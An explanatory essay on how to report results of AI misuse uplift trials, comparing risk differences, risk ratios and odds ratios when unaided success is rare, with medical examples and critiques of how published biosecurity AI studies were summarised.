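# Absolute and relative measures of AI uplift when unaided success is rare

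## What a misuse trial compares, and four ways to state the result

A misuse uplift trial measures how much access to an AI system raises people's chances of completing a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for one. Suppose 100 people attempt such a task with the internet alone and 1 succeeds, while 100 similar people attempt it with both the internet and an AI system and 4 succeed. The people with AI were four times as likely to succeed. Their success rate was three percentage points higher, and 96 of them still failed. These statements are all correct, but they give very different impressions of the danger.

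Medical researchers have faced this difficulty for decades. In *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2024) cite two 1992 studies in which physicians' readiness to treat a patient depended on the scale used to describe the treatment's effect. They also cite M. C. Sheps, who in 1958 split the problem into two decisions: "whether we shall count the failures or the successes", and whether to compare them in relative or absolute terms. AI trials involve the same decisions, which matter most when almost nobody succeeds unaided.

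### How the trial works

A person can attempt a task for the first time only once, either with AI or without it, so researchers compare groups. If participants chose for themselves whether to use AI, those who did might also be more able or more determined, and a gap between the groups would be weak evidence that AI helped. Random assignment lets chance decide who gets access, so any remaining imbalance in ability or motivation is also due to chance, and statistics can allow for it.

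*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for uplift studies, defines them as randomised trials that measure the causal effect of AI access or use on an outcome. It also documents how loosely the field uses the word "uplift". The UK AI Safety Institute ties the term to harmful tasks, the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance, and OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model. In a misuse trial, uplift is best understood as the change, positive or negative, that AI access causes in people's success at a task.

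*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, which ran in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to an AI group and 76 to a control group. Over eight weeks, both groups worked without guidance on five tasks with harmless materials that together represented a workflow with dangerous uses. The control group could use search engines, online textbooks and video sites, but the researchers blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. The AI group had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from judged whether it met a fixed standard.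 The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

Some of these choices determine what the percentages mean. Hong and colleagues kept all 153 people in their main analysis, including 25 who left early or missed too many sessions, because dropping them could have unbalanced the randomised groups. The AI group also included people who hardly used the models. The trial therefore measured the effect of having access to AI, which may be smaller than the effect of using it well.

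The control group keeps internet access because a would-be misuser already has it, and the question is what AI adds. But keeping AI away from the control group is hard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI, warns that AI-written material now fills parts of the web and that control participants can use commercial AI tools after hours. In the 2025 trial, 4 of the 76 control participants reported occasional AI use, and excluding them did not change any conclusion. If control participants get more help from AI than this, their success rate moves closer to the AI group's and the trial understates the uplift.

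Success without AI is rare by design. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, wrote in a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the trial was meant to find out whether novices could use AI to do laboratory tasks that were otherwise beyond them. A task that half of all novices can finish with a search engine would be a poor stand-in for the barriers that keep most people from causing mass harm. Skill is one of those barriers, and *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with the same two-group design, lists carrying out complex protocols among the main obstacles for novices.

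The success rate is even lower when success means completing several tasks. Hong and colleagues planned on 53%, 58.5% and 42% of the control group passing the three core tasks. If passing one task had no bearing on passing another, 13% would pass all three. The researchers assumed that people who did well at one task would tend to do well at a related one, so they expected 18.8%. In the trial, 5 of the 76 people in the control group, or 6.6%, passed all three.

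### Two rates and the measures built from them

A trial with a yes-or-no outcome boils down to four counts. For the example at the start they are:

| | Succeeded | Failed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI group | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| Control group | 1 | 99 | 100 |

The baseline success rate, p0, is the share of the control group that succeeds, here 0.01. The assisted success rate, p1, is the share of the AI group that succeeds, here 0.04. Epidemiologists call such shares "risks" because the events they study are often illness or death. In *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of the standard handbook for reviewers of medical trials, Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024) keep the word by convention even when the event is welcome, which is why the measures that compare success rates are called the "risk difference" and "risk ratio".

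The **risk difference**, p1 minus p0, is the absolute measure. In the example, it is 0.03, or three percentage points. This should not be confused with the percentage increase, which is 300 percent for the same rise from 1% to 4%.

The **risk ratio** is p1 divided by p0, which is 4 here. It is the relative measure people mean when they call something "four times as likely".

The **odds ratio** compares the two groups' odds of success, meaning the number of successes for each failure. The odds are 4 to 96 in the AI group and 1 to 99 in the control group, and dividing the first by the second gives 4.125. This is close to the risk ratio only because nearly everyone in both groups fails. The two differ more when success is common, and readers often confuse them.

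The **failure ratio**, which epidemiologists call the survival ratio, is the risk ratio calculated with failures instead of successes. Here it is 0.96 divided by 0.99, or about 0.97, so AI access made failure 3 percent less likely.

Sheps's question about what to count therefore matters for the risk ratio but hardly at all for the other measures. Higgins and colleagues work through the switch from counting successes to counting failures. The risk difference changes sign, from plus three points to minus three, and the odds ratio becomes its reciprocal, going from 4.125 to about 0.24. The risk ratio changes from 4 to 0.97, which is not the reciprocal of 4. The same results from 200 people can therefore be reported as "four times as likely to succeed" or "3 percent less likely to fail."

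Medical writers often add the **number needed to treat**, the inverse of the risk difference. In a misuse trial, it is the number of people who must have AI access for one more of them to succeed, on average. In the example, it is 1 divided by 0.03, or about 33. This is a net figure, so any people who would have succeeded alone but fail because of AI advice offset part of the gain.

The table defines five measures, abbreviated RD, RR, OR, FR and NNT, and gives the formula for calculating p1 from each one when p0 is known.

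| Measure | Definition | Value for 1% and 4% | Value if AI has no effect | p1, from p0 and the measure |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Risk difference | p1 − p0 | 0.03 | 0 | p0 + RD |
| Risk ratio | p1 / p0 | 4 | 1 | RR × p0 |
| Odds ratio | [p1 / (1 − p1)] / [p0 / (1 − p0)] | 4.125 | 1 | OR × p0 / (1 − p0 + OR × p0) |
| Failure ratio | (1 − p1) / (1 − p0) | 0.97 | 1 | 1 − FR × (1 − p0) |
| Number needed to treat | 1 / (p1 − p0) | 33.3 | infinite | p0 + 1 / NNT |

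With both rates in hand, every other measure follows, provided that no denominator is zero. A reader who knows that the odds ratio is 4.125 and that 1% of the control group succeeded can compute p1 as 0.04125 divided by 1.03125, which is 0.04, and from there the risk difference and everything else. Some conversions skip the intermediate step:

- RD = p0 × (RR − 1)
- RR = 1 + RD / p0
- RR = OR / (1 − p0 + p0 × OR)
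- FR = 1 − RD / (1 − p0)
- OR = RR / FR

Only the last of these, which Colnet and colleagues prove, does not require p0. It also explains why the odds ratio and the risk ratio nearly agree in the example. When almost everyone fails in both groups, the failure ratio is close to 1, so dividing by it changes little.

### What a single number leaves out

Converting one measure into another requires p0, the unaided success rate, which a reader cannot recover from a single measure. A risk ratio of 4 could describe a rise from 1% to 4% or from 20% to 80%. A risk difference of three points could describe a rise from 1% to 4% or from 50% to 53%. The rise from 1% to 4% also gives an odds ratio of 4.125, but so would a rise from 50% to about 80%. Its failure ratio of 0.97 would also result from a rise from 34% to 36%. These situations are entirely different for a misuse assessment, because in some of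 them the task was not much of a barrier even without AI.

The same risk ratio can correspond to very different absolute effects, as a medical example used by Colnet and colleagues shows. Treatment for high blood pressure multiplied the five-year risk of stroke by 0.6 in patients at moderate risk and in those at mild risk. About 20 in 100 moderate-risk patients would have had a stroke without treatment, so doctors had to treat 13 people to prevent one stroke. In the mild-risk group, 15 in 1,000 would have had one, so doctors had to treat 167 people to prevent one stroke.

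*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026), a study by the company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Accuracy on a set of problems differs from the share of people who succeed, but the multiple is ambiguous in the same way. It would fit a rise from 5% to 21%, or from 20% to 83%. Righetti, by contrast, writes of a possible future uplift of "15 percentage points". Without the baseline rates, we can't tell which of these two effects is larger.

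Two measures together are usually enough to work out the baseline, p0. Dividing the risk difference by one less than the risk ratio gives p0, so "three points" and "four times" together imply a baseline of 0.03 / 3, or 1%. The risk difference and the odds ratio are less useful together because they can fit two different baselines. A rise from 1% to 4% and a rise from 96% to 99% both have a risk difference of three points and an odds ratio of 4.125, because the failure rate in the second case falls from 4% to 1%, the reverse of the rise in the success rate in the first.

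The simplest remedy is to publish the counts. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance that accompanies the main reporting checklist for medical trials, recommends reporting the result for each group with both a relative and an absolute measure, because neither alone "gives a complete picture of the effect". Published reviews cited in *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* found that only 8% to 20% of trials report both kinds of measure. Hong and colleagues chose the difference between the two success rates as their main measure in advance, then summarised the result as a risk ratio. But they also printed the number of successes in each group, so readers can calculate any measure.

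All these formulas use the true values of p0 and p1, but a trial can only estimate them from a limited number of people. A 95% confidence interval is calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the trial. A wider interval means a less precise estimate. For the three core tasks in the 2025 trial, Hong and colleagues estimated a risk ratio of 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. At the low end, AI would cut the success rate by about three-quarters, and at the high end it would multiply it by more than two and a half.

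## What happens to each measure as the control group's success rate nears zero

Only 5 of the 76 people in that trial's control group succeeded, and the risk ratio divides by their success rate, p0. Dividing by such a small number gives a large ratio, and a slight change in p0 changes the ratio a great deal. The risk difference subtracts p0 instead, so the same change affects it only slightly.

### A constant gain and a constant multiple

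Suppose AI access adds two percentage points to the success rate on each of five tasks, which differ only in how many people succeed unaided.

| p0 | p1 | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Failure ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 52% | 2 points | 1.04 | 0.960 |
| 10% | 12% | 2 points | 1.2 | 0.978 |
| 1% | 3% | 2 points | 3 | 0.980 |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 2 points | 21 | 0.980 |
| 0% | 2% | 2 points | none | 0.980 |

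The risk ratio equals 1 + RD / p0, so with a constant gain, each tenfold fall in p0 makes RD / p0 ten times larger, from 0.2 to 2 to 20. The ratio grows without limit as p0 approaches zero and is undefined at zero. Yet the last two rows describe almost the same situation. With 1,000 people in each group, the number who succeed rises from 1 without AI to 21 with it in one row, and from 0 to 20 in the other.

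Now suppose instead that AI access always makes success five times as likely.

| p0 | p1 | Risk ratio | Risk difference | People given AI per extra success |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 50% | 5 | 40 points | 2.5 |
| 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 points | 25 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 5 | 0.4 points | 250 |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 5 | 0.04 points | 2,500 |

A tool that makes novices five times as likely to succeed could get half of them through the task, or it could help only one in 2,500.

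Real tasks need not follow either pattern, but there is reason to expect the largest multiples on the hardest tasks. *Additional reason to require reporting of underlying rates* (BMJ, 2011), a reader's response to an editorial, argues that because of the shape of the normal distribution, the rarer an outcome is, the larger the relative difference in having it tends to be, and the smaller the relative difference in avoiding it. If skill is normally distributed and AI raises everyone's skill by half a standard deviation, success on a task that half of people can do unaided rises from 50% to 69%, a ratio of 1.4. On a task that 2.3% can do, it rises to 6.7%, a ratio of 2.9. On a task that only 0.13% can do, it rises to 0.62%, a ratio of 4.6. The increase in skill is the same in all three cases, but the absolute gain shrinks from 19 percentage points to about half a point. A bigger multiple on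 a harder task is therefore weak evidence that AI helps more with that task.

### Upper limits

Because no success rate can exceed 100%, the risk ratio can be at most 1 / p0 and the risk difference at most 1 − p0. If 25% of people succeed unaided, the ratio can't exceed 4 and the difference can't exceed 75 percentage points, even if everyone succeeds with AI. If 1% succeed unaided, the limits are a ratio of 100 and a difference of 99 points. A policy triggered only by fivefold increases could therefore never be triggered on a task with a 25% baseline.

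If a study publishes only a multiple, readers can still work out the highest success rate its control group could have had, because the AI group's rate cannot exceed 100%. Zhang's figure of 4.16 times the accuracy is possible only if the novices without AI scored 24% or less.

Chao, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios*, note that the usual formula for a confidence interval does not account for the limit that the baseline sets on the ratio. In one of their invented trials, all 60 people in one group have the outcome, against 5 of 60 in the other. The ratio is 12, the highest possible with that baseline, but its confidence interval runs from 5.18 to 27.77. The limit is also uncertain, because 5 out of 60 is compatible with a true baseline of about 1% to 15%, which would put the highest possible ratio between 75 and 6.5.

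*On Modeling and Estimation for the Relative Risk and Risk Difference* (2015) shows that the odds ratio has no such limits, because any odds ratio is compatible with any baseline between 0 and 1. In *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research*, Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2020) want medical researchers to give up the risk ratio. Using 140,620 trials, they show that the risk ratio moves towards 1 as the outcome becomes more common. They hold the odds ratio constant in that comparison, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts that the odds ratio is the right measure. The upper limit on the risk ratio needs no such assumption, and it is enough to rule out large risk ratios on easy tasks.

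The risk difference also has a lower limit, because AI can't reduce the success rate by more than p0. This limit matters more when p0 is near zero. If 1% of people succeed unaided, bad advice can lower the rate by at most one percentage point, while good advice could raise it by up to 99. A trial of a very hard task can therefore show large gains but hardly any losses.

### How an error in the baseline spreads

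Suppose researchers overestimate the baseline by a small amount e. Their risk difference comes out too low by e, whatever the baseline. Their risk ratio becomes p1 / (p0 + e), and subtracting the true ratio gives the error:

p1 / (p0 + e) − p1 / p0 = −e × p1 / [p0 × (p0 + e)]

When e is much smaller than p0, overestimating the baseline p0 by e changes the ratio p1 / p0 by about −e × p1 / p0². The factor p1 / p0² measures how sensitive the ratio is to an error in the baseline. It is 40 for a rise from 10% to 40% and 400 for a rise from 1% to 4%, though both have a ratio of 4. Overestimating the baseline by a tenth of a percentage point lowers the first ratio to 3.96 and the second to 3.64.

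A large error in the baseline changes the ratio more when the baseline is underestimated than when it is overestimated by the same amount. If the true rates are 1% without AI and 4% with it, overestimating the baseline by half a point lowers the ratio from 4 to 2.7, while underestimating it by half a point raises the ratio to 8.

A 10% error in p0 changes the ratio by roughly 10% at any baseline, but proportional errors are large when successes are few. Suppose there are two groups of 100, with 4 successes in the AI group and 1 in the control group. The ratio is 4 and the risk difference is 3 percentage points. A second control success would halve the ratio to 2 and reduce the difference to 2 points. With no control successes, the ratio would be undefined and the difference would be 4 points. With 80 successes in the AI group and 20 in the control group, the ratio is again 4, but one more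 control success only lowers it to 3.8.

That one person's success may not be due to luck. A control participant who secretly uses a chatbot at home and succeeds because of it can halve the ratio in the first trial but barely change it in the second.

Higgins and colleagues note that the risk difference can be calculated for any trial, even one with no successes in either group, but that reviewers usually add 0.5 to each count to obtain a ratio when the control group has no successes. The resulting ratio depends partly on the added 0.5.

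### Why two tasks can change places

Because the two measures respond differently to the baseline, they can produce different rankings of where AI helps more. Suppose AI raises success on task A from 0.5% to 3% and on task B from 20% to 40%. Task A has the larger ratio (6 versus 2), but task B has the larger absolute gain (20 percentage points versus 2.5).

Since RD = p0 × (RR − 1), and RR − 1 is five times as large for task A as for task B, B has the larger absolute gain whenever its baseline is more than five times A's. Here it is 40 times A's. Both rankings are correct. If equal numbers of people attempt each task, AI creates eight times as many additional successes on B, but it increases the number of people who succeed at A by a larger factor.

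Shannin and Brumback (2022), in *Death or survival, which you measure may affect conclusions*, found such reversals in published medical figures. In June 2020, 0.9% of Italians aged 40 to 49 with diagnosed COVID-19 had died, against 7.5% of Mexicans of that age. At ages 60 to 69, the rates were 10.6% and 25.3%. Mexico's rate was 8.33 times Italy's in the younger group and only 2.39 times Italy's in the older group, but the difference was larger in the older group, at 14.7 percentage points against 6.6. Shannin and Brumback set aside other differences between the countries, such as how many mild cases each one detected, so the figures don't measure what Mexican hospitals could have achieved. Still, an official deciding which age group to treat first could reach opposite answers from the same four rates, depending on whether they compared ratios or differences.

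The failure ratio agrees with the risk difference in that example, as it generally does when success is rare. It equals 1 − RD / (1 − p0), which is roughly 1 − RD when p0 is near zero. In the table of two-point gains above, it settles at 0.98 while the risk ratio climbs to 21. In the table of fivefold increases, it would go from 0.56 at the top to 0.9996 at the bottom. Shannin and Brumback's second case, bankruptcy among American melanoma patients, has rates as low as those in many misuse trials. Melanoma multiplied the yearly risk of bankruptcy by 3.11 among the oldest patients and by 2.16 among the youngest, but the increases were 0.095 and 0.446 percentage points, respectively. The ratios for avoiding bankruptcy ranked the two age groups in the same order as the percentage points did. Matched people without melanoma were 0.095% more likely to avoid bankruptcy in the oldest group and 0.45%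 more likely in the youngest.

If researchers count failures instead of successes, the relative measure remains stable as the control group's success rate nears zero. But it then adds little information beyond the risk difference, and most readers would learn nothing from a value such as 0.98.

Shannin and Brumback also prove that if the risk ratio for success and the risk ratio for failure put two tasks in the same order, the risk difference and the odds ratio will too. This holds for any rates. For four rates drawn at random between 0 and 1, all the measures they studied agree five times out of six, but that frequency means little here because rates in misuse trials are not spread evenly over that range. Few researchers seem to check whether the two risk ratios agree. *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification* (2021) cites only two earlier articles on how counting the opposite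 outcome can reverse a comparison made with a single measure.

### The contraceptive pill warning of 1995

In October 1995 the UK Committee on Safety of Medicines wrote to doctors that "third-generation" contraceptive pills carried about twice the risk of blood clots of older pills. About 1 in 7,000 women on the older pills had a clot, compared with 2 in 7,000 on the newer ones (Gigerenzer, 2009, *Making sense of health statistics*).

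In June 1996 the MP Jeremy Bray gave Parliament figures very close to these (Hansard, 1996). He put the yearly rate at 15 cases per 100,000 women on the older pills and 30 per 100,000 on the newer ones, compared with 5 among women not taking the pill. The risk ratio between the newer and older pills was 2. The risk difference was 0.015 percentage points, or one additional case a year for roughly every 6,700 women who used the newer pills instead of the older ones. For the 1.5 million British women then using the newer pills, these rates imply about 225 additional cases a year. Bray estimated 75 to 150, with one or two additional deaths.

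The committee had advised that nobody needed to stop taking the pill, but many women did. In *Health information and health outcomes*, Del Bono, Francesconi and Best (2011) compared conceptions just before and just after the announcement. Over the following five months, conception rates rose by more than 7%, abortion rates by more than 9% and birth rates by 6% to 7%, mostly among women under 25 and women of lower socioeconomic status. Gigerenzer cites an estimate of 13,000 more abortions in England and Wales in the following year, and a cost to the health service of £4 million to £6 million.

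Gigerenzer believes that the absolute figure would not have caused such a panic. This is plausible given a study he describes of 150 gynaecologists. A third did not understand what a 25% reduction in risk from breast cancer screening meant, and most of those believed screening would save 250 of every 1,000 women, when the best estimate was about 1. But Del Bono and colleagues measured the effect of the whole episode, including an emergency announcement and massive press coverage, so nobody can tell from their data how much of it the word "twice" caused.

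Medical reviewers still find a higher risk with the newer pills, although Del Bono and colleagues write that new evidence later disproved the original studies. *Combined Oral Contraceptives and the Risk of Thrombosis* links the two hormones in the newer pills, desogestrel and gestodene, to some of the highest clot risks among combined pills. *Combined Oral Contraceptives and Venous Thromboembolism* gives European Medicines Agency estimates that 5 to 7 of every 10,000 women taking pills with levonorgestrel, an older hormone, have a clot each year, compared with 9 to 12 of every 10,000 taking pills with desogestrel or gestodene. The ratio is still a little under 2, but the absolute increase is 4 or 5 per 10,000, about three times the 1.5 per 10,000 in Bray's figures, because the estimated baseline is so much higher.

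### When the baseline is zero

The risk difference can miss an important change when a task is dangerous, even though it looks like the sober choice in the pill case. It is the same for a rise from 0% to 2% as for a rise from 50% to 52%, but the first rise may mean that people of a certain skill level can do the task for the first time. How much the first few successes matter depends on how many people try and how much damage one success can do.

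In a COVID-19 vaccine trial that Shannin and Brumback discuss, about 1.3% of the people given a placebo fell ill, compared with 0.08% of the vaccinated. The vaccine prevented 94% of cases, but the risk difference was only 1.2 percentage points because few people in either group caught the disease during the trial. An AI system that raised a success rate from 0.08% to 1.3% would produce the same small difference while making success about 17 times as likely.

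The risk ratio conveys such a change better, but it is undefined when p0 is zero, the case where the argument is strongest. Reporting both success rates works better than using either measure, but it still doesn't show whether the task was truly impossible without AI. If 1% of people could do it unaided, a control group of 100 would have no successes about 37% of the time. A group of 1,000 would almost certainly have some, but if the true rate were 0.1%, it would also have none about 37% of the time.

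## Odds ratios, and why they are read as "times more likely"

Two widely repeated findings about AI and biology, "4.16 times more accurate" and "4.7x", are odds ratios, though they look like risk ratios. Whenever AI has an effect, the odds ratio is further from 1 than the risk ratio calculated from the same success rates. Reading an odds ratio as "times as likely" therefore overestimates how much AI multiplied the success rate.

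### Where odds ratios come from

Researchers report odds ratios mostly because logistic regression, the standard method for analysing yes-or-no outcomes, produces them, and seldom because they are easy to understand.

Suppose researchers want to allow for participants' laboratory experience as well as their access to AI. They could add up contributions to the success rate, such as 3 points for AI and 5 points for experience, but sums like these can fall below 0% or rise above 100%. Multiplying can also go wrong, since quadrupling a 30% chance gives 120%. Logistic regression avoids the problem by adding up contributions to the natural logarithm of the odds, which can take any value at all. A simple model for a trial is:

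log[p / (1 − p)] = a + b × AI + c × experience

Here AI is 1 for people with access and 0 for people without it. Access adds b to the log odds at every level of experience. This multiplies the odds by e^b, so e^b is the odds ratio. If success rises from 1% to 4%, the log odds rise from −4.595 to −3.178. The difference is 1.417, and e^1.417 is 4.125, the same odds ratio that the raw counts give.

Statistical software prints b or e^b by default, but getting the two success rates takes another step, which many researchers skip.

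Epidemiologists have a further reason to use odds ratios. They often start with people who already have a disease and compare their past exposures with those of healthy people. They can't calculate from such a study what share of exposed people fall ill, but they can calculate an odds ratio. This reason doesn't apply to misuse trials, which follow two groups forward and count the successes in each. Some statisticians, including Doi and colleagues, also favour the odds ratio because they expect it to vary less across different baselines, though others dispute this.

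### Why a rare baseline is not enough

Rearranging its definition shows why the odds ratio equals the risk ratio divided by the failure ratio:

OR = [p1 / (1 − p1)] / [p0 / (1 − p0)] = (p1 / p0) × (1 − p0) / (1 − p1) = RR × (1 − p0) / (1 − p1)

If AI has more than a slight effect, the failure ratio is close to 1 only when nearly everyone fails in both groups.

Epidemiologists often teach a looser version of this rule, that the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio when the outcome is rare. The approximation can fail even when only 1% of the control group succeeds, because AI can make success common in the group that uses it, as these examples with a 1% baseline show.

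| p0 | p1 | Risk ratio | Odds ratio | Odds ratio divided by risk ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 2% | 2 | 2.02 | 1.01 |
| 1% | 10% | 10 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 50% | 50 | 99 | 1.98 |
| 1% | 90% | 90 | 891 | 9.9 |

The approximation works when an AI system barely helps, but it fails in the case that matters most, when the system helps a great deal. In the last row, "891 times as likely" is impossible, because nothing can be more than 100 times as likely as an event with a 1% chance.

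When the baseline is close to zero, the odds ratio is roughly the risk ratio divided by 1 − p1, where p1 is the AI group's success rate. The odds ratio therefore becomes more misleading as p1 rises. It is about a tenth larger than the risk ratio when p1 is 10%, and about twice as large when p1 is 50%.

### "4.16 times more accurate"

The February 2026 study by Scale AI and SecureBio tested 57 novices in two cohorts. Ten people, mostly with degrees in subjects like English, psychology and film, worked for two months on written and multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, or standard question sets. They alternated between using AI and only the internet, so each person served as their own comparison. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program in Python. They did longer coding tasks, usually one each, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to work with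 or without AI. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for many questions to 13 hours for the longest task.

The alternating design prevents a few talented people from making one condition look better. But the answers to the study's 206 written and multiple-choice questions came from only ten people, so they can't be treated as if each came from a different person.

Zhang's abstract gives the result as "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The results section labels the same interval an odds-ratio interval and gives adjusted accuracies of about 5% without AI and over 17% with it. That is a 3.4-fold increase, or 12 percentage points.

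The two accuracies confirm that 4.16 is an odds ratio. Multiplying the odds by 4.16 takes a 5% accuracy to 18%, while multiplying the accuracy by 4.16 takes it to 21%. Rounding can't explain the difference, because even if the accuracy was 4.5% without AI and just under 18% with it, the ratio would be only 4.0. The earlier upper limit of 24% for the control group's accuracy assumed that 4.16 was a ratio of accuracies, so it does not apply.

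The confidence interval shrinks in the same way. With a baseline of exactly 5%, its limits, odds ratios of 2.63 and 6.87, correspond to accuracies of 12% and 27%. AI would then have multiplied accuracy by between 2.4 and 5.3, a still substantial gain of 7 to 22 percentage points.

The appendix describes the study's statistical models in detail only for features of the participants' written responses, such as signs of frustration. For yes-or-no features, the main model was a logistic regression that allowed for differences between participants and between questions. Zhang does not write out the model behind the 4.16, so readers can't tell exactly what it adjusted for.

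The results for individual tasks show how much the choice of measure matters. The table uses the mean scores that Zhang reports, and the odds ratios treat each mean score as if it were a success rate. The Virology Capabilities Test and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test are multiple-choice tests, Fragment is a coding task from the ABC-Bench benchmark, and Long-Form Virology is a multi-part design exercise.

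| Task | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 5.4 | 22.6 points | 7.1 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 4.0 | 30.9 points | 6.1 |
| ABC-Bench Fragment | 0.167 | 0.778 | 4.7 | 61.1 points | 17.5 |
| Long-Form Virology | 0.582 | 0.534 | 0.92 | −4.8 points | 0.82 |

The Virology Capabilities Test has the largest ratio, and Fragment has by far the largest difference. Zhang's introduction presents the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, with its roughly fourfold increase, as the most extreme case, although this test leads on neither measure. Zhang also describes the gap on this test as larger than the gap on the Virology Capabilities Test, which is true of the difference but not of the ratio.

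On the ABC-Bench task Fragment, the score was 17% without AI and 78% with it, so the odds ratio is nearly four times the ratio of the scores. These figures are imprecise because each coding task had only about 15 participants, split between the two conditions. On Evasion, another ABC-Bench task, both groups scored zero, so the difference is zero and neither ratio can be calculated.

Long-Form Virology is the only one of the eight benchmarks on which the AI group did not do better. Zhang attributes this to the researchers giving all the human participants the key scientific paper, which removed the need to search for it and left less for AI to add. The decline was small enough to be due to chance.

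Later writers have dropped the word "odds". *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, repeats that novices with AI were "4.16 times more accurate" and contrasts this with the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which found no significant gain in its main outcome. The review infers that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. Converting the odds ratio to a risk ratio weakens this contrast only a little, because the resulting 3.4-fold increase is still far above the laboratory trial's estimated risk ratio of 0.79.

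*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists Zhang's odds ratio of 4.16 in the same table column as 2.53, an "uplift ratio" for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4. A reader comparing the two numbers would conclude that the effect in Zhang's study was 64% larger. Using Zhang's ratio of accuracies, 3.4, would reduce the difference to about 34%. Neither comparison means much because the two studies used different tasks and scoring, but the first also compares two different kinds of ratio.

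### "Almost five times more likely"

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute), a government body that tests advanced AI models, described its own result more carefully. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave results for non-experts who wrote laboratory protocols, or step-by-step instructions, for recovering a virus. Those who used leading AI models had "significantly higher odds of writing a feasible protocol" than those with only the internet, with an odds ratio of 4.7 (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

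Transformer, a news publication about AI, reported this odds ratio as "almost five times more likely" in *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Most readers would interpret it the same way. Whether that is roughly right depends on the two groups' success rates, which UK AISI did not give with the odds ratio. The next table shows what an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean at three possible baselines. The third column gives the success rates implied by the ends of the confidence interval.

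| p0 | p1 if the odds ratio is 4.7 | p1 if it is 2.8 or 7.9 | Risk ratio at 4.7 | Risk difference at 4.7 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 4.5% | 2.8% or 7.4% | 4.5 | 3.5 points |
| 10% | 34% | 24% or 47% | 3.4 | 24 points |
| 40% | 76% | 65% or 84% | 1.9 | 36 points |

"Almost five times more likely" is a fair summary of the first row but badly wrong for the third, where AI less than doubles the success rate. Yet the third row has the largest absolute gain, with AI enabling ten times as many additional people to write a feasible protocol as in the first row. A journalist who corrected "almost five times" to "almost twice" would make the finding sound less alarming despite this larger gain.

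An odds ratio published without success rates still limits the possible risk ratio and risk difference. If 4.7 is correct, the risk ratio must be between 1 and 4.7. The risk difference can't exceed (√OR − 1) / (√OR + 1), which is 37 percentage points, reached when success rises from about 32% to 68%. At the upper end of the confidence interval, the maximum is 48 points. The true gain could therefore be anything from a fraction of a point to several dozen points, a range too wide for most decisions about safeguards.

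The odds ratio also depends on what counts as "feasible". UK AISI scores AI-written protocols from 1 to 10, and a score below five means that at least one essential component is missing. Its staff confirmed in a laboratory that selected protocols worked. If they used the same cut-off for protocols that people wrote, and many people without AI scored just below it, a modest improvement in those protocols could produce a large odds ratio. A person who can write a feasible protocol may still be unable to carry it out.

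UK AISI also commissioned a trial whose results, given in percentage points, are harder to misread as multiples. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 157 people to attempt cybersecurity challenges with or without AI. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technically trained participants. Most of the trial's estimates for completing a whole attack were not statistically significant, so the gap between 18 and 5 may be due to chance.

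### How adjustment can change an odds ratio

Even when researchers label an odds ratio correctly, its size depends on which other variables are in their model. Suppose that in a trial, exactly half of the AI group and half of the control group have laboratory training.

| Participants | Without AI | With AI | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Untrained | 10% | 50% | 40 points | 5 | 9 |
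| Trained | 50% | 90% | 40 points | 1.8 | 9 |
| Everyone | 30% | 70% | 40 points | 2.3 | 5.4 |

AI multiplies the odds of success by 9 for both untrained and trained people, but by 5.4 when the two groups are combined. A logistic regression with AI access as its only variable would give 5.4, and adding training as a second variable would raise the figure to 9.

The odds ratio changes after adjustment because the odds for a mixed group are not the average of the odds for its members. Statisticians call this property **non-collapsibility**. People usually expect such a change to come from confounding, but here neither group contains more trained people than the other. The overall risk difference is the average of the risk differences for the two kinds of participant. The overall risk ratio is also an average, although it gives more weight to the people who succeed more often unaided. The overall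 odds ratio can lie outside the range of the separate odds ratios, as it does here.

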